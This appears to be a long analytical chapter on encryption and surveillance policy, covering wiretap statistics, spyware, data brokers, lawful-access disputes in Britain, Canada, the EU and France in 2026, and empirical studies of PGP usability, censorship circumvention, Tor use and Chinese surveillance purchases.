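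| Period | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Stayed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2014 | 32,539 | 147 | 15 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | about 2,300 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

Until 2014, encryption was rare in wiretaps and the police usually got past it. In 2025 it turned up in at least 30 per cent of wiretaps, and in 93 per cent of those the police failed to read the encrypted communications. The true share of wiretaps with encryption is probably higher, because prosecutors had not yet sent in their reports on 329 of the wiretaps. Without those, it is 37 per cent.

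The total number of wiretaps fell by 58 per cent in ten years. Drug cases account for nearly all of the fall, from 3,292 applications in 2015 to 887 in 2025. Police may be using fewer wiretaps because dealers have moved to encrypted apps, but at least part of the fall has other explanations. The Drug Enforcement Administration went from 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 to 416 in 2025, and said this was because it had cleared a backlog the year before. Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security went from 133 to 23 and blamed government shutdowns, staff losses and new priorities.

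A wiretap that "stayed unread" may still have been useful. The count covers wiretaps in which officials couldn't decipher messages, even if they also listened to ordinary phone calls and collected metadata.

The figures also leave out most of what the American state collects. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts notes that they exclude interceptions under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One section of that act allows the government to collect the messages of foreigners abroad with help from American companies, and the government had 268,590 targets under that section in 2023. The figures also exclude search warrants for stored emails, orders for metadata, searches of seized phones and purchases of data, because these aren't wiretaps.

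The FBI objects that the counts leave out cases in which agents never asked for a wiretap. At a public event in 2015, FBI official Amy Hess said that agents don't bother to ask when they expect a suspect to use encryption, as The Intercept reported in *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). This is plausible, but neither Hess nor the Justice Department lawyer beside her could say how many such cases there were.

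Cost limits wiretapping too. The average wiretap in 2025 ran for 47 days and cost $92,963, presumably mostly for the labor of listening. At that price, wiretapping a million people would cost about $93 billion, so ordinary wiretaps were never a practical way to monitor the whole population, even when nobody used encryption.

### Going dark, or a golden age?

FBI officials have complained since at least 2011 that they are "going dark", meaning that they have legal authority to intercept communications but increasingly lack the technical ability. The wiretap figures support this complaint far better now than they did at first. In 2015, when the argument was most heated, encryption defeated 11 wiretaps nationwide.

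The FBI has also weakened its own case by overstating how many phones it could not open. In 2017 and 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, repeatedly said agents had been unable to open nearly 7,800 in a year. The FBI then admitted that it had counted many phones more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, replied to the complaint in a 2011 article with Kenesa Ahmad. They argued that the police were living in a "golden age for surveillance". Mobile phones record where their owners go. Call and message records show who knows whom, which used to take weeks of following people around. Companies keep databases about nearly everybody. Swire and Ahmad asked whether an agency would rather have its powers of 1990, with wiretaps that encryption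 hardly ever hindered, or its powers of 2011, with some encryption and all the new sources. They thought any agency would choose 2011.

The test still works reasonably well. For example, Computer Weekly's *Privacy will be under unprecedented attack in 2026* (2026) reports that campaigners in Britain found the government had quietly let police search 150 million passport and immigration photographs for faces caught on camera. No police force could have done that in 1990, even with a warrant.

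*Don't Panic*, a report published in February 2016 by a group convened by Harvard's Berkman Center, reached a similar view. It predicted that companies wouldn't adopt end-to-end encryption everywhere, because many of them make money from reading their users' data. It also predicted that metadata would stay unencrypted, since networks need it, and that household devices with microphones and cameras would give investigators new ways to listen and watch.

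The first prediction did badly. Two months later, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for a billion people, although its owner, now called Meta, makes its money from advertising. The prediction about metadata has held up, and Meta still collects a lot of it from WhatsApp.

The two descriptions can both be accurate, because they concern different information. Detectives can find out where a suspect has been more easily than ever, but they may find it harder than in 1990 to learn what the suspect is planning, and location records don't make up for that. Access to the new sources is also uneven. A national agency can buy or build nearly any tool, while a small-town police department may have one officer who knows how to get data out of a phone. Swire's test treats agencies as a single group, so it misses the investigators with the best grounds for complaint.

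### Getting the information somewhere else

An FBI training document from January 2021, which a transparency group later obtained, lists what agents could get from each messaging service. Signal could supply only the dates a user registered and last connected. WhatsApp could report every 15 minutes whom a suspect was messaging, but not what they said. Apple could often hand over the messages themselves from a cloud backup.

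#### Metadata and cloud copies

Metadata is easy to search, so a small number of suspects can lead to a very large number of people. The first Snowden document that newspapers published was a secret court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. Analysts could start from one suspicious number and follow its contacts for three steps. If everyone calls 75 people and there is no overlap, that takes in 75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575 people. In January 2014 President Obama cut the limit to two steps, a policy change that required no new cryptography and reduces the total to 5,700.

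That month, an official oversight board found that the programme had not made a concrete difference to the outcome of any counterterrorism investigation the board examined. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

Cloud backups can also undo end-to-end encryption. A phone that backs up its messages may upload the key with them, which lets the company read them. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, which Apple withdrew in Britain, prevents this by leaving the keys with the user. But customers have to switch it on, and the messages of those who do may still be readable in the backups of friends who haven't.

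#### Data brokers

In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Several federal agencies have got around this by buying location data without a warrant from data brokers, who buy it from the makers of apps such as games and weather apps. Government lawyers argued that the ruling doesn't apply to information anyone can buy.

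In a 2022 report that the government released the following year, an advisory panel told the director of national intelligence that the data agencies can buy now covers nearly everyone. It includes information that agencies could once have got only by targeting a particular person, if at all. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop these purchases, but the Senate didn't take it up. Encryption doesn't keep location data out of this market, because apps are designed to send users' locations to the companies that make them.

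#### Cables and suppliers

The Snowden documents also described collection on a much larger scale. Under the Tempora programme, GCHQ tapped the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic through Britain and kept the content for three days and the metadata for thirty. Another programme, which GCHQ ran with the NSA, tapped the private links between the data centres of Google and Yahoo. Traffic on those links was unencrypted, even when the user's connection to the website was encrypted. Google encrypted its links soon after learning of this.

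Other documents show that the NSA requested about $250 million a year for a project that included influencing the design of commercial encryption products so that it could exploit them. The random number generator Dual_EC is the best-known suspected result. A budget request is good evidence of what an agency wanted and was willing to pay for, but it doesn't prove that any particular product has a deliberate weakness. Agencies also describe their programmes optimistically when they ask for money.

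The documents are now at least 13 years old. They show that mass collection existed when most traffic was easy to read, and no comparable leak covers the period since. Encryption must have made tapped content less useful. States may still tap traffic for metadata, or store ciphertext in the hope of decrypting it later with a quantum computer, but the scale is unknown.

#### Spyware

An agency that can't read a message intercepted from a cable can try to read it on the sender's or recipient's phone. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is the most famous program for this. It can infect a phone without the owner tapping on anything, then copy messages and switch on the microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments, for use against crime and terrorism, and in 2021 it reported having 60 customers in 40 countries. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment for International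 Peace counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones, from NSO or its competitors, between 2011 and 2023. Researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, opposition politicians and lawyers in several client states.

An NSO price list that The New York Times obtained in 2016 gives unusually clear numbers for the cost formula. NSO charged $500,000 to set up the system and $650,000 to infect ten phones, so the first ten cost $115,000 each. Another hundred cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. That is less than a tenth of the cost of an average American wiretap, although it doesn't include paying the officers who read the results. Infecting a million phones at that rate would cost $8 billion, and long before then somebody would notice the spyware and the flaw it exploits would be fixed. Spyware therefore suits a government with hundreds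 of enemies better than one that wants to watch everybody, and infecting hundreds of phones is enough to cripple an opposition movement or a newspaper.

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 users. According to *Encrypted Messaging Platforms Still Under Attack*, by the American privacy group EPIC, the suit alleged that NSO had created WhatsApp accounts and used WhatsApp's servers to reach users' phones. A federal judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and the following May a jury awarded WhatsApp more than $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed. The case gave WhatsApp's users some protection from one supplier, but it did not hold any government responsible for choosing the targets.

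Police have also hacked a whole network. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and many of its customers were drug traffickers. In 2020 French police, working with the Dutch, got into the company's server and sent all the phones software that copied their messages. Three years later, Europol said that investigators had analysed over 115 million conversations from about 60,000 users, and that 6,558 people had been arrested. The operation counts heavily against the strongest version of "going dark". But it was possible because one company could update all its phones, which Apple and Google can also do with theirs.

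#### AI systems that find flaws

Spyware depends on mistakes in a phone's software that the software's maker hasn't found or fixed. Finding them used to take skilled people weeks or months. By 2026 the strongest AI systems could do much of this work, and sometimes write the attack as well.

Phone makers can use such systems to check their code before they release it, which should leave fewer mistakes to exploit. Attackers can use them to look for the mistakes that remain. They can also compare a new update with the old version, work out what it fixed, and attack phones that haven't installed it. People with recent phones that update themselves will probably benefit. Those whose phones no longer get updates are in more danger, and they include many of the activists whom Rosenbloom wants cryptographers to design for.

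Whoever controls the AI system also decides who may use it for this. Developers generally reserve the full capability for approved organisations, such as software makers, security firms and some government bodies, and give the public a version that refuses the more dangerous requests. This keeps the tools from ordinary criminals for a while. It also lets a private company choose which defenders get them first, and outsiders can't easily check what an intelligence agency does with its access. Models with open weights are weaker, but anyone can run them and remove the restrictions, so the delay may be short.

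These systems already figure in the debate over exceptional access. A researcher at Citizen Lab, the Canadian group that has exposed many uses of Pegasus, argued in the autumn of 2026 that threats from AI had changed significantly since June and that communication systems shouldn't contain built-in weaknesses, according to the anoni.net community's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026). Natalie Campbell of the Internet Society similarly said in Gulf News' *Canada defends data bill amid fears of cybersecurity vulnerabilities* that criminals' capacity to exploit such openings was growing exponentially. She gave no measurements, so "exponentially" probably just means "fast". Still, she seems right that the danger is growing, since a weakness that only a few agencies had the staff to find in 2012 is riskier when software can search for it.

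### The case for access

Supporters of scanning messages point out that police usually don't have a suspect until somebody reports an image, and that most reports come from companies that scan their services. The scanner turns each picture into a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. It doesn't need to analyze the rest of the conversation. Each time someone shares such a picture, the victim suffers again, sometimes decades after the abuse. Scanning can stop this even when nobody has identified the offender. In TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2026), Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes these images, says the scale of the problem makes it a mistake to limit detection to individual suspects.

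The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 20.5 million reports in 2024. In December 2020, a change in European privacy law made scanning messages for abuse legally doubtful, and Facebook stopped doing it in the European Union. The center said that reports concerning the EU fell by 58 per cent over the next 18 weeks. There's no reason to think that abuse fell by half, so a lot of it presumably went unreported. The figure doesn't show how many of the missing reports would have led to a rescue or an arrest, since many reports concern duplicates or pictures that turn out to be legal.

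Supporters of ordinary policing argue that legislatures should decide whether the police can intercept communications. Legislatures have allowed interception under a warrant for decades, but a few companies ended this without a vote by changing their software. The change benefits kidnappers as much as journalists. In their view, the police are asking to keep a power they already had. Opponents reply that the old power had practical limits, including the $93,000 cost of a wiretap, while a built-in method of access could work on everyone.

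Canada's government cites a wave of extortion threats sent over WhatsApp as a more concrete example, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). This is a weak argument against encryption, because the victim has the threatening message and can show it to the police. The police lack the sender's identity, so the example supports wider access to metadata and subscriber records, which much of the Canadian bill is about.

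### Four disputes at the end of 2026

#### Britain and Apple

When Apple went to court in early 2025, the British government wanted the case left off the public list of hearings to keep even the existence of the dispute secret. The tribunal refused, and in April 2025 it named the parties, according to the November judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The narrower order followed in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

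The government argued that confirming an order would harm national security. It lost in November because it had already told so many people. The tribunal inferred that officials had authorised press briefings, and officials had also allowed Apple to brief members of the American administration, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary from chambers whose barristers acted on both sides. The tribunal thought anyone with even a passing interest in the subject knew about the notice.

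The ruling helps overseers only a little. Privacy International and Liberty, which are challenging the same power, had to leave for part of the hearing in September. They and Apple had to leave for another part, and the tribunal gave two further judgments that the public can't read. The order still stands while both sides wait for the 2027 hearing. TechRadar's *A victory for privacy* points out that British customers still can't use Advanced Data Protection, although iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted.

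Apple therefore still holds the keys to most British backups and can open them when it receives a valid warrant. Britain has obtained much of the access it wanted to British users' data without Apple building anything. An Apple spokesperson said the company was "gravely disappointed", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

#### Canada's Bill C-22

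Canada's Lawful Access Act would let the government require companies to build technical means of supplying data to the authorities. It would also lower the standard for making a company identify a subscriber to "reasonable grounds to suspect". The House of Commons passed the bill on 18 June 2026, after a day in which members had 30 minutes to review it clause by clause in committee, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026).

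A Senate committee sent the bill back to the full Senate on 25 November with 11 amendments. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, counts only three that the bill's sponsor opposed. One requires that orders be necessary and proportionate, one creates an annual report on demands for subscriber information, and one broadens the definition of a "systemic vulnerability". A company may refuse to do anything that would create such a vulnerability, but the definition still excludes risks that affect only people under a warrant. Officials might argue that GCHQ's proposal to add a hidden listener to a suspect's conversation affects nobody else, even though every user's app would need the ability to hide a listener.

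The Canadian government says that critics have misread Bill C-22. Its spokesman David Taylor told AFP that the bill doesn't permit back doors, and that a "safe bridge" would let companies push data out without anyone coming in to get it. He also said that Canada is the only G7 country without such a law. Meta told senators that it might withdraw services, and Signal told them that it would not compromise its security to stay, according to NetNewsLedger's *Meta and Signal raise encryption concerns over Canada's lawful access bill* (2026). Apple said in the spring that the bill could force it to insert back doors, and that it would never do so, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns Canada's Bill C-22 Could Force Encryption Backdoors* (2026). TechRadar's *Digital rights advocates urge EU to step in and save encryption* reports critics' claim that a minister could secretly give orders to European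 companies with users in Canada. These threats and warnings come from parties trying to change the bill, so they may not predict what anyone will do once it is law.

Metadata could matter more than encryption. The bill would require companies to keep it for up to six months, a period the government reduced from a year, according to Bronskill (2026) in *Liberals' 'lawful access' bill vulnerable to constitutional challenge*. Some senators wanted to limit this requirement to records that companies already keep. Officials replied that the limit would defeat a key purpose of the bill, because they also want data such as the signals between phones and cell towers. The amendment failed, and an attempt to reopen it ended in a 6–6 tie. Geist, a law professor who testified against the provision, concludes that a company would have to start collecting the data or leave the country. Signal has so little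 data to hand over because it chose not to collect it, and this kind of law would take away that choice.

#### Message scanning in the European Union

A temporary European law had allowed companies to scan private messages for child abuse material since 2021. It lapsed in April 2026 after the European Parliament voted, by a margin of one, not to extend it, according to *The EU just revived a law that lets Meta and Google scan* (Sims, 2026). The law came back in July even though 314 members voted against it and 276 in favour, because rejection at that stage required 361 votes, a majority of all members and not just those voting.

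The revived law runs until 3 April 2028 and doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for teenagers, scan messages under it.

Negotiations over a permanent law are stuck on who may be scanned. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects and only with a judge's permission. The member states and the European Commission want to make the voluntary scanning of everybody permanent. By late November the member states were apparently considering how to bypass Parliament's negotiators. A compromise under discussion in early December would adopt both kinds of scanning, and a campaigner quoted in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*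 called it ridiculous. The final session was due on 8 December.

More than 600 scientists from 34 countries wrote to the negotiators that week. They said that fingerprinting known images is less precise than its makers claim and easy to evade. They were more worried about scanning for new images and for "grooming", in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. This scanning relies on guesswork, and the scientists don't believe anyone can get its error rate below a few per cent.

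Suppose a scanner wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent messages. If it checks 100 million messages, of which 10,000 are abusive, and catches all 10,000, it also reports about a million innocent ones. Only about one report in a hundred is then correct, and somebody has to review them all. The Internet Watch Foundation's technology chief has dismissed objections like these as misconceptions about how detection works. He has a point about known images, where a match is much better evidence than a guess about the tone of a chat. But detecting grooming relies on such guesses, so large numbers of false reports are hard to avoid.

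#### France

The French government wanted the power to make WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram give investigators access to encrypted conversations. *Loi "résilience"* (Loupia, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that the government had given this up, but only until the end of the parliamentary session. The government hoped the concession would free a cybersecurity bill that had been stuck for more than a year. France's own security agency recommends hybrid encryption, so the state was asking companies both to strengthen their encryption and to provide a way around it.

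## Experiments and statistical studies of privacy and surveillance tools

Campaigners in these disputes tend to assume that people will protect themselves if the law allows it, while governments tend to assume that better surveillance helps them keep order. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, neither of which follows from the mathematics or the archives.

### What researchers choose to work on

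Rogaway wanted to know why academic cryptographers had done so little to hide who talks to whom, so he compared the influence of two papers. One was Chaum's 1981 proposal to send messages through a chain of relays. In the other, from 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for a ciphertext to reveal nothing about the message.

By October 2015 the papers had similar numbers of citations, 4,481 for Chaum's and 3,818 for Goldwasser and Micali's. For each paper, Rogaway looked up where the ten most-cited papers citing it had appeared. Eight of Goldwasser and Micali's ten were at the leading conferences on cryptography and theoretical computer science. Chaum's ten were in places such as journals and conferences on networks, operating systems and mobile computing, none of which specialises in cryptography. The two lists had no journal or conference in common.

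Rogaway rejects the explanation that cryptographers favored Goldwasser and Micali's approach over Chaum's because it was mathematically precise and Chaum's wasn't. Chaum's idea could have had a precise definition of security too, though nobody published one until 2003, and cryptographers embraced Diffie and Hellman's paper even though it was informal. Rogaway found a better clue in the introductions to later papers. Goldwasser and Micali's followers present technical questions and announce that they have solved them, whereas Chaum's followers start from a social problem and write more cautiously. He concludes that considerations outside science decide which problems a field treats as its own.

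Rogaway's count is good evidence that the two groups had separated, but weaker evidence of why. Twenty papers is a small sample, and he already believed that his field had turned away from politics. Relays have to work on a real network, which is a decent reason to publish at a networking conference. The separation didn't stop the work, and Chaum's idea led to Tor, free software that millions of people use to pass web traffic through a series of volunteers' computers.

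#### From papers to patents

A team led by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and Abeba Birhane studied how research in computer vision, the study of how computers interpret images, has contributed to surveillance. According to a press summary of their 2025 *Nature* paper (Nature Asia, 2025), they collected more than 19,000 papers presented at a major conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers contributing to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced far more of these papers than any other country.

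The team also closely read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents. Clark, in *Computer vision research feeds surveillance tech as patent links spike 5×*, reports that 90 of the papers and 86 of the patents extracted data about humans. This could mean recognising faces, following shoppers or analysing the inside of a home.

Many of the papers didn't make this obvious, because researchers in the field often call anything a computer detects an "object", even a person. Myra Cheng, one of the team, told 404 Media that the habit makes it easier to ignore what the work might do to people (*How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*). Rogaway made much the same complaint about calling a key-issuing authority a "private key generator".

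Birhane described the results as "pervasive and normalised surveillance" in LatestLY's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents, study finds*. The numbers don't fully support that description. Extracting data about humans isn't always surveillance, since a car has to detect a pedestrian before it can brake for one. Companies also patent many things that they never sell. The conference grew several times over in those decades, which must account for some of the fivefold rise. But the study shows that people who develop surveillance tools routinely draw on openly published research. Publishing cryptography in the 1970s gave outsiders something that intelligence agencies already had, whereas publishing a better way to recognise faces may mainly help those who own the cameras.

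### Whether people can use the tool

By the late 1990s PGP had a version with a graphical interface, which its makers advertised as suitable for novices. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested this claim on 12 people who used email regularly but couldn't explain how public-key cryptography differs from secret-key cryptography. All had attended college, and they included programmers, a medical student and a writer.

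Each participant played a political campaign volunteer who had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues in an encrypted and signed email. Participants had 90 minutes and the manuals, and a researcher playing the colleagues answered their emails.

Only four participants succeeded. Three sent the secret without encrypting it, including one who seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it for him. Seven encrypted messages with their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't open them. Another misunderstood the system and generated keys for all of his colleagues himself. Eight people obtained their colleagues' real keys, but only three wondered aloud whether the keys were genuine. A company that secretly substituted its own keys, as in the Diffie-Hellman example, might well have fooled the other five.

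With only 12 participants, four successes are consistent with a true success rate among similar people of anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent. The participants were also using the program for the first time, and some would presumably have improved with practice.

But practising is risky. All three people who leaked the itinerary did so while trying things out, which is how most people learn a word processor. Whitten and Tygar point out that once a secret has been sent unprotected, even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't read it. They also observe that people use a computer to send email, and want the security to work without their attention.

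Sixteen years later, researchers tested Mailvelope, a newer PGP program that works inside ordinary webmail, on ten pairs of people. Nine pairs failed, and only one of those nine exchanged public keys, according to BuzzFeed News. One participant said that in real life she would have given up after five minutes and phoned.

Email programs that find the keys automatically have done much better. In a comparison of two versions of one such program, people did equally well whether they encrypted each message themselves or left it to the program. This suggests that the main obstacle was managing keys rather than pressing an "encrypt" button. But their users have to trust whoever supplies the keys, as users of messaging apps do.

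### Whether people want it

The people in these laboratory tests were told to protect a secret. To study whether people will use a protective tool when nobody asks them to, Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students in Beijing software that gets around the Chinese government's block on many foreign websites.

They recruited about 1,800 students. Of these, 331 already paid for such software, so the researchers followed them separately and divided the others at random:

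| Group | Students | Free software | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The software normally cost $25 a month, but the students got it free for 18 months. They could set it up in less than a minute, and it then ran by itself. The encouragement lasted only four months. Students first received newsletters about blocked foreign news sites, then four quizzes, each with an answer on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. They earned $2.50 for every correct answer.

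Access alone had very little effect, and nearly half the students never used the software. Without encouragement, fewer than 5 per cent used it to read foreign news, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by a Stanford research centre. Students who also got the encouragement went from almost no time on the *New York Times* Chinese site to 5.6 minutes a week. Even American subscribers to the newspaper average only 12.9 minutes a week on its site. The students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and when their free access ran out, about 23 per cent of those newly exposed to it paid to continue.

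#### Fear or lack of interest?

Chen and Yang doubt that fear was the main reason the students avoided foreign news. The quizzes worked even though they offered only a few dollars, which is unlikely to overcome a serious fear of the government. When China blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, a group of students who noticed spent more time on its site. Although the students knew that the software recorded their browsing, 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used it at least once to look at pornography.

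The last of these is weak evidence, since a student who is relaxed about pornography may still be nervous about politics. But the evidence as a whole supports the researchers' view that students underestimated foreign news because they had never read much of it. Yang told the American Economic Association (2019) that people had long treated censorship as a matter of supply, and added, "We need to tell people where to look."

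Reading the news changed what students thought. SCCEI reports that students newly exposed to it were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. Their trust in the Chinese government was 21.3 per cent lower, and they were 64 per cent more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad. They were no more likely to protest. The researchers also ranked all the students on a combination of these measures. Access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a clear but modest shift.

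Students passed on some of what they learned. If one student actively read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang put this figure into a simple model of the student population. In the model, information would fade before spreading far if only a few students sought out foreign news, but all students would become informed if every student received both access and encouragement.

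The model assumes that the government wouldn't respond, which seems unlikely. The experiment took place between 2015 and 2017, and China has since tightened its rules on such software. University students in Beijing aren't typical of China, though one might expect them to be more curious about foreign news than most people. The software gave access to blocked websites, whereas PGP hides messages from eavesdroppers, and someone with no interest in foreign newspapers may still care a great deal about private messages.

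People sometimes adopt a protective tool in large numbers without encouragement, usually when they lose something they already enjoy. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts on China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Many users got software to reach it, and then visited other blocked sites for the first time. Something similar happened in Britain in July 2025, when a new law required pornography sites to check their visitors' ages. Proton, which sells software that can make a user appear to be in another country, said British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400 per cent within minutes. This is the company's own figure for a brief surge, and it doesn't show how many people kept the software. But it suggests that people can find such tools quickly when they know what they are missing.

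### Who uses Tor

Tor's users chose it without encouragement from researchers. Most use it to visit ordinary websites, but some visit hidden services, which are websites that can be reached only through Tor and whose location is also secret. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) estimated how many people did each by collecting data at Tor's entry nodes, the first relays that users connect to. Whoever runs an entry node can see which country a user is in and roughly whether the traffic is going to a hidden service, but not what the user reads.

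The researchers treated visits to hidden services as a rough measure of harmful use, because these sites are disproportionately illicit. They sorted countries with the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses political rights:

| Countries | Tor users visiting hidden services on an average day |
|---|---|
| Free | 7.8% |
| Partially free | 6.7% |
| Not free | 4.8% |
| All | 6.7% |

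Lindner concludes in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that free and mostly rich countries suffer more of the potential harm from Tor, while people under repressive governments get a disproportionate share of the benefit. Jardine told Inverse that free countries also host most of the network's infrastructure. The countries with the most reason to shut the relays down are therefore running them for people elsewhere.

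The Tor Project, the non-profit behind the software, objected to treating all hidden services as illicit. Its director at the time, Isabela Bagueros, pointed out that Facebook, the BBC and the *New York Times* all offer hidden versions of their sites so that people can reach them safely from countries with censorship. The measure can also undercount illicit use, because people can commit crimes on ordinary websites.

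Lindner says that he and his colleagues took great pains to acknowledge these exceptions, but thinks one would have to be "willfully naïve" to deny that most hidden-service traffic goes to harmful content. Some evidence supports him. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 survey that found child abuse material on 206 of 1,171 hidden services (17.6 per cent), and says that such sites are the most popular by measured visits. But those measurements can include visits by police and automated programs. On the other side, NYU's *Tor users* describes research which found that people who edit Wikipedia through Tor, whom the site normally blocks to prevent abuse, make contributions as valuable as those of other editors.

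Even if every visit to a hidden service were harmful, more than 92 per cent of Tor users in free countries would be doing something else on an average day. The difference between countries may not mean that people in free countries are more inclined to misuse Tor, because censorship gives many people an innocent reason to use it. If two countries have the same number of drug buyers on Tor but only one blocks foreign news, the buyers will be a smaller share of Tor users in that country.

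Jardine (2016), in *Tor, what is it good for?*, compared countries between 2011 and 2013 and found that Tor use was highest in the most repressive and the freest countries, and lower in between. He suggests that people in the most repressive countries have the greatest need for anonymity, while those in the freest have the best opportunity to use Tor.

### What surveillance technology does for a state

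A government can adopt surveillance technology without persuading millions of people to install anything. In the 2023 paper *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang (who also ran the Beijing experiment) and Noam Yuchtman studied when local governments in China buy it. They combined news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest with records of nearly 3 million government contracts. In the quarter after unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition software and the high-resolution cameras it needs.

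It is harder to tell whether the purchases prevented later protests, because the places that bought the most were often those with the most unrest. A simple comparison might make it look as though cameras cause protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials cannot control. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

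The finding about prevention rests on indirect evidence and is less secure than the finding about purchases. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest. An area that buys cameras may also employ more police or arrest more organisers, and those measures could have kept people at home. News reports of protests in a heavily censored country are also bound to be incomplete.

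Companies also produced about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning a government contract for facial recognition than before, and some of the extra products were for commercial customers. Kalluri's team showed that research feeds into surveillance patents, while these surveillance contracts seem to have funded further innovation.

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. After introducing it, counties spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep everybody reasonably content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone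 else. This closely resembles the argument that rulers with obedient AI systems would no longer need to offer their staff anything in return for cooperation.

#### Syria

Anita Gohdes studied killings by the Syrian government in *Repression Technology* (2020). She used software to classify more than 60,000 records of killings as targeted at a particular person or indiscriminate, and compared them with internet access in each area. A larger share of the killings was targeted in areas where people had better access.

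Gohdes argues that the government learned whom to kill by monitoring what people did online. If she is right, cutting off the internet made it harder for the opposition to organise but also deprived the government of this information.

However, she measured internet access and inferred the surveillance from it. The government may also have cut connections in places it was about to shell, in which case its military plans would explain both the lack of access and the indiscriminate killing. In addition, people with a working connection can more easily report how somebody died. Her explanation is still plausible, but these problems make it hard to say how much of the pattern was due to surveillance.

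A state can also suppress a movement without any such technology. *Analyzing protest mobilization on Telegram* reports that Russia and Belarus tried to block Telegram and failed. In Hong Kong, by contrast, the authorities arrested people who ran Telegram channels. After China imposed a security law in June 2020 with sentences of up to life in prison, many residents closed their Twitter and Facebook accounts, and shops took down notes supporting the protests. A study of only cameras or internet access would miss this kind of fear.

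### Does a free tool spread unaided?

The experiments found more obstacles to private communication than the mathematics or PGP's quick spread around the world would suggest. Most of Whitten and Tygar's participants couldn't use PGP correctly, and most of the students in Beijing ignored foreign news that they could read for free.

Part of this disagreement comes from studying different people. Those who downloaded PGP in 1991 had gone looking for it, and many were programmers, while the experiments tested people who had not gone looking for such a tool. About 18 per cent of the students in the Beijing experiment were paying for similar software before it began, compared with the 3 to 5 per cent that Chen and Yang cite for wider groups in China. A free tool can therefore spread unaided among people who already want what it offers, but they may be a small part of the population.

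Low adoption affects even the people who do use encryption. Suppose 3 per cent of a population encrypts its messages. The state can still read everyone else's as easily as before, and metadata may reveal who the 3 per cent are. It then has the resources to break into the phones of those who interest it most. When billions of people have encryption by default, using it no longer attracts attention. Tor depends even more on wide use, because it hides each user among the others and works badly if there are few of them.

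The experiments also help explain why publishing public-key cryptography wasn't enough to bring it into general use. Somebody had to spare users from handling keys and build the encryption into a product they already wanted. Messaging companies did both, but as a result most people's private communication depends on a company's decision to keep providing encryption.

The archives may also give too hopeful an impression of what open research does. Publishing public-key cryptography helped citizens, but open research on computer vision has contributed to thousands of surveillance patents. Rogaway's comparison suggests that open research didn't automatically help citizens within cryptography either, since the field's leading conferences mostly neglected the problem of hiding who talks to whom.

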